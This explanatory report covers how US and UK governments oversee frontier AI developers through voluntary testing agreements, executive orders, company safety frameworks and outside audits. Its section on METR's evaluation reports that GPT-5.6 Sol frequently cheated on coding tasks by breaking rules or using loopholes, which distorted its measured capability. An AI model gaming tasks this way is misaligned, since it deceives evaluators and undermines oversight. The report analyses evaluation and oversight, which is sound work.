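# How states oversee frontier AI developers through voluntary frameworks and third-party audits

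## What does it mean to oversee AI developers without licensing them?

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) companies by finding out what they are building, pressing them to manage its risks and occasionally stopping them. In many regulated industries, the state's power over a company starts with a licence. An airline that loses its licence, for example, must stop flying. Companies that build the most capable AI models do not need a licence in the United States or the United Kingdom. Governments there test models by agreement, ask for voluntary promises and look to outside auditors to check whether the companies keep them. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to make some of these promises legally binding.

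### Frontier developers and what outsiders cannot see

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware counted five major ones in the United States: Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic (*Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*).

Definitions of the frontier differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. California's law SB 53 uses computing power instead. According to National Law Review's summary, it defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's threshold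 is easy to apply because a developer can count operations before any testing. Capability tracks the danger more closely, as Brundage and colleagues argue, but a model must be tested before a capability threshold can be applied.

The developer usually holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), the training records, its own test results and the logs of what customers do. Outsiders mostly get what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, which means they can send the model questions and read the answers. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so the public version's answers can mislead testers about what the model is able to do. For this reason, developers often give government testers a version with reduced safeguards (measures, such as refusals and filters, that stop a released model from helping with dangerous tasks),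 according to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department.

Some models never reach the public because developers keep them for internal use or for selected customers. Companies also withhold certain details, such as how they think someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon. Much of this secrecy is legitimate, and Brundage and colleagues accept it, but they object to the one-off contracts that give outsiders access. The public rarely sees these contracts, which let the developer influence the timing and scope of an assessment and whether anyone publishes the result.

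The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, described how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Unlike a car on sale, an unreleased AI model is available to outsiders only if the developer provides it.

CAISI also has much less money than its British counterpart. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's; Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, put the ratio nearer to one-sixth. But even a richer institute with perfect access would not know everything, because the developers themselves do not. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies have limited ability to anticipate the outside risks of their own systems, and that pressure to meet a release date can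 push safety staff to narrow their checks or sign off early.

### Two frameworks, an evaluation and an audit

People often confuse four terms in this field, partly because two of them contain the word "framework". Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might help an amateur break into computer networks.

A developer's *company safety framework* is its published set of rules on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. It might promise to withhold any model that can carry out a network attack unaided until certain filters work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that these documents set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer cannot manage the risks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve of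 them, found that the commitments were often too vague to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that copied every leading practice among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

A *voluntary framework* is an arrangement that a government sets out or brokers, and that developers may join or leave without breaking a law. One example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The governments used this voluntary framework to ask for company frameworks. The unofficial copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen signatories. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model whose risks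 it could not keep below them. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate".

An *evaluation* answers the question "what can this model do?" In the example, testers would give the model a practice network and see how far it gets. When the evaluation takes place before release, it is a pre-deployment evaluation. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that the public had not yet seen. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for measuring companies as well as models.)

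An *audit*, by contrast, checks whether a company does what it says. A third-party auditor would check whether the developer ran the network tests that its framework promised, whether the filters were on at release, and who signed the decision. The audit's assurance level, meaning how far anyone can rely on its findings, depends on the auditor's access, time and independence. Brundage and colleagues propose four such levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information that the company supplies. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception, which Brundage and colleagues consider not yet feasible.

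A model evaluation and a company audit can reach opposite results. Evaluators may find a model alarming even though the auditor confirms that the company fully followed its own rules, because those rules were weak. A company may also skip every test it promised and still release a harmless model. A government told that the model passed should therefore not assume that the company did, or the reverse.

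### Five levels of state influence

A government can know something about a model without being able to do anything about it. It helps to sort what a government can do into five levels, all familiar from outside AI.

| What the state does | An everyday example |
|---|---|
| Learns | Doctors report measles cases to a health authority, which counts them. |
| Advises | A foreign ministry publishes a travel warning, which travellers may ignore. |
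| Rewards or penalises cooperation | Customs officers inspect fewer shipments from importers who have joined a security programme. |
| Delays or conditions a release | Two large companies must wait for competition officials to review their merger, and may have to sell a division first. |
| Forbids or withdraws | A food agency orders a contaminated product off the shelves. |

AI already provides examples at every level. CAISI's tests let the US government learn about models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also advises developers. It found several of the weaknesses listed in the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models, according to Transformer. The state can also reward and penalize developers because it is a customer. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* describes testing in the United States as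 voluntary, but adds that the federal government buys a good deal from many of the companies it invites to take part. A harsher case came in March 2026, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. The dispute was over military use, not safety testing, but other developers could see what might follow a refusal. The Trump administration has gone further by delaying and then approving OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and by restricting two Anthropic models in June 2026.

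A company still decides whether to release its model as long as the state only learns, advises, rewards or penalises. Officials take over at least part of that decision when they delay, restrict, forbid or withdraw a model, or set conditions on it. *Direct intervention* means a government act of this kind aimed at a particular model. A statute that binds all developers alike does not count, but an order under that statute against one model does. A month's delay that the developer agreed to does not count. Cases are harder to classify when officials only make a request, but the company knows its federal contracts are coming up for renewal.

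A government can reach these levels in any order. It may have the power to ban a product it knows little about, or know a lot about a product and have no power over it. In Transformer's account, CAISI is close to the second case, because it has strong technical staff but nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to them.

### Preclearance, and why US policy disclaims it

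*Preclearance* is a legal duty to get government permission before releasing a product. For example, a manufacturer cannot sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Strictly speaking, a licence covers a company or an activity, while preclearance applies to each product, but people in AI policy often call both "licensing".

In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which invites developers to let the government examine certain models before release. The same section states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The reason given in the order's opening paragraph is that the United States leads in AI because of its talent and its refusal to stifle innovation with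 "overly burdensome regulation". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* also traces the clause to the administration's concern for American competitiveness.

A month earlier, the press reported that the administration was considering a compulsory review. Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after lobbying calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Fenwick's lawyers noted that an early proposal gave the government 90 days with each model, while the signed version gives it up to 30.

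The disclaimer applies only to one section of one order, and a later section preserves whatever authority the law already gives federal agencies. An administration can therefore disclaim preclearance and still restrict a model under an older power, as happened within the month. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in December, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that a Senate bill to license advanced models would in effect formalise the administration's existing approach. This is a journalists' judgement and is contestable, because a company that needs approval by statute is in a different legal position from one that fears an order might come, though the difference may feel small in the days before a launch.

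### Co-regulation

*Co-regulation* falls between a voluntary promise and a licence. A statute sets a duty, and a voluntary code offers one way to meet it. English building regulations, for example, require that people can escape from a building in a fire. Official guidance describes designs that will normally meet this requirement, and an architect may use a different design but has to show that it also meets the requirement. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers may sign a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they have done so.

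Under co-regulation, a developer that refuses to sign a code still has a legal duty. If it declines the European code, it must find another way to prove that it has met that duty, whereas a developer that abandons the Seoul commitments has no legal obligation under them. California's SB 53 is similar but looser. It requires developers to adopt written frameworks and report safety incidents, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains, so companies still write their own rules but must have them.

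### From Bletchley to the White House Accord

The voluntary approach took shape in 2023. In July leading companies promised President Biden's White House the "safe, secure, and transparent development" of their models, and in October Biden signed a broader executive order, which Trump rescinded on his first day back in office. The UK asked developers to publish their safety policies before it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration. Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute that year. The Seoul commitments followed in May 2024. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the Trump administration turned the American one into CAISI in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the American change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national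 security", but the work of testing models for dangerous capabilities stayed much the same.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York has its own law, the RAISE Act. CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, and Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June. On 29 September Trump issued a second order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), alongside a voluntary accord with the industry. At the event, the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). By November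 CAISI had been renamed CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In early December the accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, and Congress was considering three bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

The events of 2026 don't clearly show that a government that begins by evaluating models ends up intervening against them. Testing agreements in May were followed by a restriction in June, but Transformer's reporters found that CAISI had little influence on that decision, even though it seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline.

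The other open question is which design choices give a voluntary arrangement any force. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress on the June order, lists some ways such an arrangement could leave gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

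## How do government institutes test a model before release?

A government evaluation starts with an agreement, because neither US federal law nor British law requires a developer to hand over an unreleased model. The developer gives the testers access, the testers run their tasks and report what they found, and the developer decides whether to release the model. The American and British institutes both follow roughly this order, but they differ in funding and in how much they publish. Politics has interrupted both in 2026.

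### From the agreement to the release decision

The US institute, now called CAISI, announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, having by then renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release and to do other research with the developers. CAISI's announcement does not mention a minimum testing period, a duty to submit every model or a penalty for withholding one from testing.

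The institute then gets access to the model. For CAISI, this often includes a version with reduced safeguards, which shows what the model can do. Testers who also have the release version can compare the two to see how much of that capability the safeguards block.

CAISI has not listed what else it receives, but a list from METR, a private evaluator, gives some idea. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers), a set-up guide and OpenAI's answers to a risk questionnaire. METR used the model through an API, a connection for sending it tasks and collecting its output, so the weights stayed with OpenAI.

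Some of the testing can take place in classified settings, which the agreements of May 2026 explicitly support. Officials who want to know whether a model could help build a weapon may need to compare its answers with secret information, and the questions alone could give something away. The price is that outsiders cannot check the work, and the developer may not see all of it either. (The National Security Agency's classified benchmark, which belongs to the June executive order, raises the same difficulty.)

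Staff from other agencies may take part in the testing. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. CAISI says the agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". In practice, this means testers can tell a company about a weakness and the company chooses whether to fix it.

The public learns much less. CAISI's count of more than 40 completed evaluations includes tests both before and after release. CAISI did not break the count down by company, model or testing time, so the total doesn't show how thorough the tests were. CAISI has published assessments of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it has revealed little about how it evaluates language models, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

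CAISI stopped publishing reports in June after administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to pause while the government implemented the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing models internally. White House officials also had it take down the May announcement of its three new agreements, though the text survives in CAISI's email bulletin. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, that the administration was "working closely together" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

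The announced terms do not give CAISI any say over a model's release. When the government restricted two Anthropic models in June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which do not depend on any testing agreement.

### How UK AISI compares

UK AISI, which also relies on voluntary cooperation, has built relationships with the main developers since 2023 and routinely tests their models before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Its budget is several times CAISI's, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government-backed body of its kind in the world. The larger budget pays for more staff and more computing time, which considerably affects the test results.

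The larger difference for outsiders is that UK AISI publishes numbers about named models from American companies. It reports how many attempts a model made, how many succeeded and how long it estimates a human expert would need, so readers can judge how strong the evidence is. Nobody outside government can do this for CAISI's unpublished tests of American models.

UK AISI's access is incomplete. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had not had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. He added that its relationships let it test a range of models that represent jumps in capability across the industry. A voluntary system probably cannot support the stronger claim that the institute tests every important model.

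### What three successes in ten attempts can show

In April 2026 UK AISI published a test result for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too powerful for general release. The testers had built a cyber range, a practice network that a model can attack without harming anyone. This one, called "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, ending with control of the whole network. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts.

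The range measures whether a model can complete a long task with many steps. Mythos Preview had already succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security exercises, but each of those tests only one skill. On the range, a model that is good at every step can still fail because it loses track of what it has found or runs out of budget.

It is tempting to read 3 out of 10 as "the model succeeds 30% of the time". Ten attempts are too few for that. A coin that lands heads half the time will quite often give three heads in ten tosses. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, turns this into a range. It keeps every true success rate *p* for which the observed 30% would not be surprising, meaning that the two are no more than 1.96 standard errors apart:

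|0.30 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 10)

If the true rate were 10.8%, the standard error would be about 9.8 percentage points, and 30% would be 1.96 standard errors above the true rate (10.8 + 19.2 = 30). If the true rate were 60.3%, the standard error would be about 15.5 points, and 30% would be about 1.96 standard errors below it. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 11% to 60%.

Whether this is good enough depends on how the threshold is worded. If a company's safety framework requires extra safeguards once a model *can* complete such an attack, one success is enough to trigger them, and Mythos Preview had three. If the framework applies only to a model that succeeds more than half the time, the test has not shown that Mythos Preview is below the threshold, because the interval around its 30% score includes 50%. Testers would need around 80 attempts to narrow the interval to about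 ten points either side.

Even a model that fails all ten attempts could, by the same formula, have a true success rate of up to 28%. Attackers can also try more than once. If the true success rate were 11%, the bottom of the Mythos Preview interval, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. A threshold based on the success rate of a single attempt is therefore probably the wrong kind for a harm that needs to happen only once.

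The average number of completed steps uses more of the evidence because it includes failed attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to The Decoder. But this average is hard to turn into a rule, since the steps are not equally difficult and an attack that stops at step 22 has not taken over the network.

The interval accounts only for chance variation between attempts, and leaves out at least two other uncertainties. UK AISI limited the model to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better. The model might also do worse against a real company's network, which has its own staff and defences, than it did on a practice network. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive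 capabilities and limits* similarly notes that three successes in a test environment are only partial evidence of the model's abilities.

The result also went out of date quickly. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which UK AISI tested in May, finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. On its own, that increase is weak evidence of improvement. If two equally good versions had nine successes between them in ten attempts each, a gap of three or more would appear about 37% of the time. A second range, a simulated industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", provided better evidence. The new version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model, including the earlier Mythos, had solved it before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear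 all cyberattack*. A government that had based a decision on the April result would have had to reconsider it within weeks, even though the model's name had not changed.

### How a scoring rule can decide the verdict

The testers on the range could agree on what counted as finishing, but this was in doubt in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A government tester would face the same problem.

METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. From the results it calculates a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a ten-hour horizon means the model has an even chance of completing a job that would take a person ten hours, not that the model runs for ten hours.

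GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by breaking the rules of a task or using a loophole. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR's estimate therefore depended on how it treated the attempts that involved cheating.

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours |
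| As successes | Over 270 hours |

The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest equals nearly seven working weeks. A rule that delayed any model with a horizon above 40 hours would let GPT-5.6 Sol go on sale under the first scoring method but delay it under the third, even though the model did the same things in both cases.

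None of the methods is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure gives customers a measure of how often the model does the job as asked, but it may understate what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might have completed the task legitimately if the shortcut had been unavailable. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a high estimate. The confidence interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, R&D World reported.

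METR said that it did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. This was a good decision, because it could have applied its standard rule mechanically and announced 11.3 hours, which would have reassured people without good reason. A regulator with a fixed threshold and an approaching launch date would find it harder to say "we don't know". It would help to choose the scoring rule before the test, publish the results under alternative rules too, and state in advance what happens if the results differ.

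Testers also have to notice the cheating. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking exists may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. So a developer that supplies the model's final answers without the record of how the model reached them limits what the tester can conclude, even if the developer answers every question the tester asks.

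### Who the evaluators answer to

An evaluator can lack independence from companies or from politicians. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication because METR had received sensitive information. CAISI also lost its ability to publish, on its own government's instructions, although a government institute should be better protected against that kind of pressure.

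In April 2026 the White House asked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after four days as CAISI's director, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time, and some officials thought this was why he was asked to resign, according to the Wall Street Journal.

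The government could have had Burns step aside from Anthropic's evaluations, though there is a reasonable case for keeping a company's recent employee from judging its models and those of its competitors. Few people know how to test a frontier model unless they have worked for a company that builds one. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, came from government science and resigned after three months, and the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent institute, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

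On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute, UK AISI, until American agencies had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, and a British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request came from Cairncross's office. The senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, and that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first "because they're American companies".

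According to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story, the companies had to choose between shutting out a well-resourced tester and annoying the White House. Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. It said that only a set of US organisations had access to the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The timing fits the request but does not prove that the request was the cause, since Anthropic was also withholding the model from most of the world. Anthropic declined to comment on the report, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The British government said that UK AISI continued to work closely with both companies and with Washington, and that no country could tackle the risks alone.

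The Americans could reasonably argue that a model that can attack networks is dangerous to share before its home government has patched its own networks, and that a short wait would do the British little harm. However, the request set no public time limit, and a test that starts after release cannot prevent a dangerous release. UK AISI's larger budget did not help, because its access depended on companies in another country, whose government could interrupt that access without passing a law or issuing an order.

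On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the reversal, so the public does not know why the policy changed or whether the request could return.

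A day later The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions.

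In November AP, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had established his Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

Critics of the new arrangement fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being near the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. CAISI's old position in the Commerce Department gave it some distance from politics but little influence, and in July the White House left it out of Gold Eagle, a new programme to coordinate reports of software weaknesses across federal agencies. More people may act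 on the centre's results now that it is closer to the president. But so far it can't publish them without asking the White House first, which gives the public less reason to trust them.

It is also unclear what purpose the centre serves once companies hire their own evaluators, as Logan Koepke of the civil rights non-profit Upturn pointed out to AP. The administration's plans make his question more pressing. After meeting officials in early December, the companies that had signed the September accord aimed to convene an independent committee by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they are complying with it, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

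## What do the US voluntary frameworks of 2026 ask of developers?

The Trump administration set up two voluntary frameworks in 2026. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to let the government examine models that are unusually good at hacking before other organisations receive them. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, six companies promised to monitor their own models and to hire outsiders to check the monitoring. A company can take part in one without the other, and neither document sets a penalty for leaving.

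### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a test and a voluntary framework based on it. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA helps defend civilian ones. The Commerce Department, which housed CAISI at the time, had only a consulting role.

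Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmark for measuring how capable models are at cyber operations, and to choose a threshold on it. The Director of the NSA then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Officials may share the results with developers "as appropriate", according to the White House text.

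The designation only identifies models that the government wants to examine, so crossing the threshold doesn't count as a failure. Section 3 contains no instructions for what officials should do if a designated model proves dangerous. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into networks would fall outside the order. Ten days after the signing, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described the policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than on broader AI safety.

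Under clause (b), developers can start by asking the government whether a model qualifies, even while they are still developing it. Officials can hardly score an unreleased model they have never used, so a developer that does not ask may never receive the designation.

If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, among other things. It doesn't specify whether access means the weights, a version with reduced safeguards or just the ability to send questions. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and results from simulated attacks. It also warns that federal systems holding these details could become a target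 for hackers. Under its final section, the order creates no legal rights against the government, so a developer probably couldn't rely on it in court if officials leaked its secrets or sought access for longer than 30 days, and would need a separate contract.

The developer and the government can also choose the trusted partners together. The purpose is to give defenders a head start. A water company, for example, could use the model to find and fix security holes in its own network before criminals get a similar tool. Section 2 of the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should have easier access to such tools. But Section 3 has no criteria for choosing partners and no rule for resolving disagreements between the developer and officials. Being chosen could be worth a lot of money to a security firm, because it could work with the model for weeks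 before its competitors.

Clause (c) disclaims mandatory licensing and preclearance. A developer can decline at any stage without breaking the order. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but stresses how much institutional machinery it builds. That machinery would still be there if a later Congress made the review compulsory.

Both this order and the draft that Trump postponed on 21 May made the review voluntary, and the clearest known change is the cut from 90 days to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico's view that the change was a victory for the industry over heavier federal oversight. Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the signed order. Democratic Senator Mark Warner also welcomed it, but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily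 dismantled".

### How much of a lead is 30 days?

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that the lead on its capabilities index (a combined score from many tests) lasted a median of about seven weeks (49 days) between February 2024 and June 2026. If a developer delayed its launch by the full 30 days while its nearest rival launched on schedule, a model that would have led for 49 days would lead for 19, a loss of about 61%. Under the May draft, a 90-day delay would have been 41 days longer than the whole lead.

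The public may have to wait longer than the 30 days, because that period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they can have exclusive access. If they had it for another 19 days, the public launch would come on day 49, when the typical lead runs out. The developer could still earn money from the partners in the meantime.

However, 61% is close to a worst case for the review itself. The review lasts at most 30 days, and a developer can use the time to finish its own tests and prepare its servers. If it hands over the model 30 days before its planned launch date, the review doesn't delay the launch. The developer also keeps its lead if its rival goes through the same review, because both launches move back by the same amount. A developer loses the most if it finishes a model just before launch and faces a competitor, perhaps a foreign one, that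 doesn't take part.

A developer in a close race has the most reason to skip the review or to submit an early version of the model. Submitting an early version saves time, but the government then tests a different version from the one customers will get. That difference could matter, since UK AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview changed within weeks.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said in early August that the agencies had completed the framework by the deadline and that talks on next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House did not release the document, the testing metrics or a date for companies to start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not disclose who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The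 White House says its AI framework is done*).

Later that month the NSA said it wanted access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). This sounds much broader than the order's category of covered models, but that may be partly because the NSA has to test a model before it can tell whether the model is above the threshold.

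The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), or on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026). By 4 December there was still no report that it had done so.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the big developers had seen the framework's unpublished rules, while open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, were largely left out. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the rules. Stan's complaint about unfair advantage is plausible, because a company that knows the rules can plan a launch around them, while a smaller competitor has to guess whether they cover its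 next model.

Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer would help explain why officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from British testers. The officials may have been applying a written rule that the companies had already seen, or improvising.

### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects both to the secrecy and to who runs the test. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside body with the right expertise can catch a mistake. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model could be released without a government review, and the public would have no way of knowing. If it is too low, officials could spend their 30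 days on harmless models.

The NSA is also a likely customer of the developers whose models it examines. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, would publish criteria for trusted partners. Liu accepts that adding another assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because these centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and defence contracts.

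Those contracts are also the weak point of the proposal. The centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, for money, rather than on AI companies. They would be better placed to catch a technical error than to resist pressure from their sponsor. Their work would also have to fit into the same 30 days. Still, a second team that can see the classified tests would be better than none, and publishing criteria for trusted partners would take little effort.

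Classifying the benchmark makes sense for security reasons. Its tasks may draw on weaknesses in real systems, or on what the NSA knows about attacking them, and publishing these would help the attackers the order is meant to stop. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, which would raise the scores without making the models better at real attacks. A developer that wanted to avoid the review could instead adjust its model to score just below a published threshold.

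These reasons justify hiding the tasks, and perhaps the exact threshold, but they are a much weaker case for hiding the whole framework. Learner drivers know which mistakes will fail them even though examiners don't announce the route in advance. The White House could publish the procedure, the criteria for partners and the number of models it has reviewed without revealing any of the tasks.

### The White House Accord

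The accord of 29 September fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI. Microsoft, which signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, did not sign the accord. The executive order that Trump signed the same day, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and contains no requests or requirements for developers.

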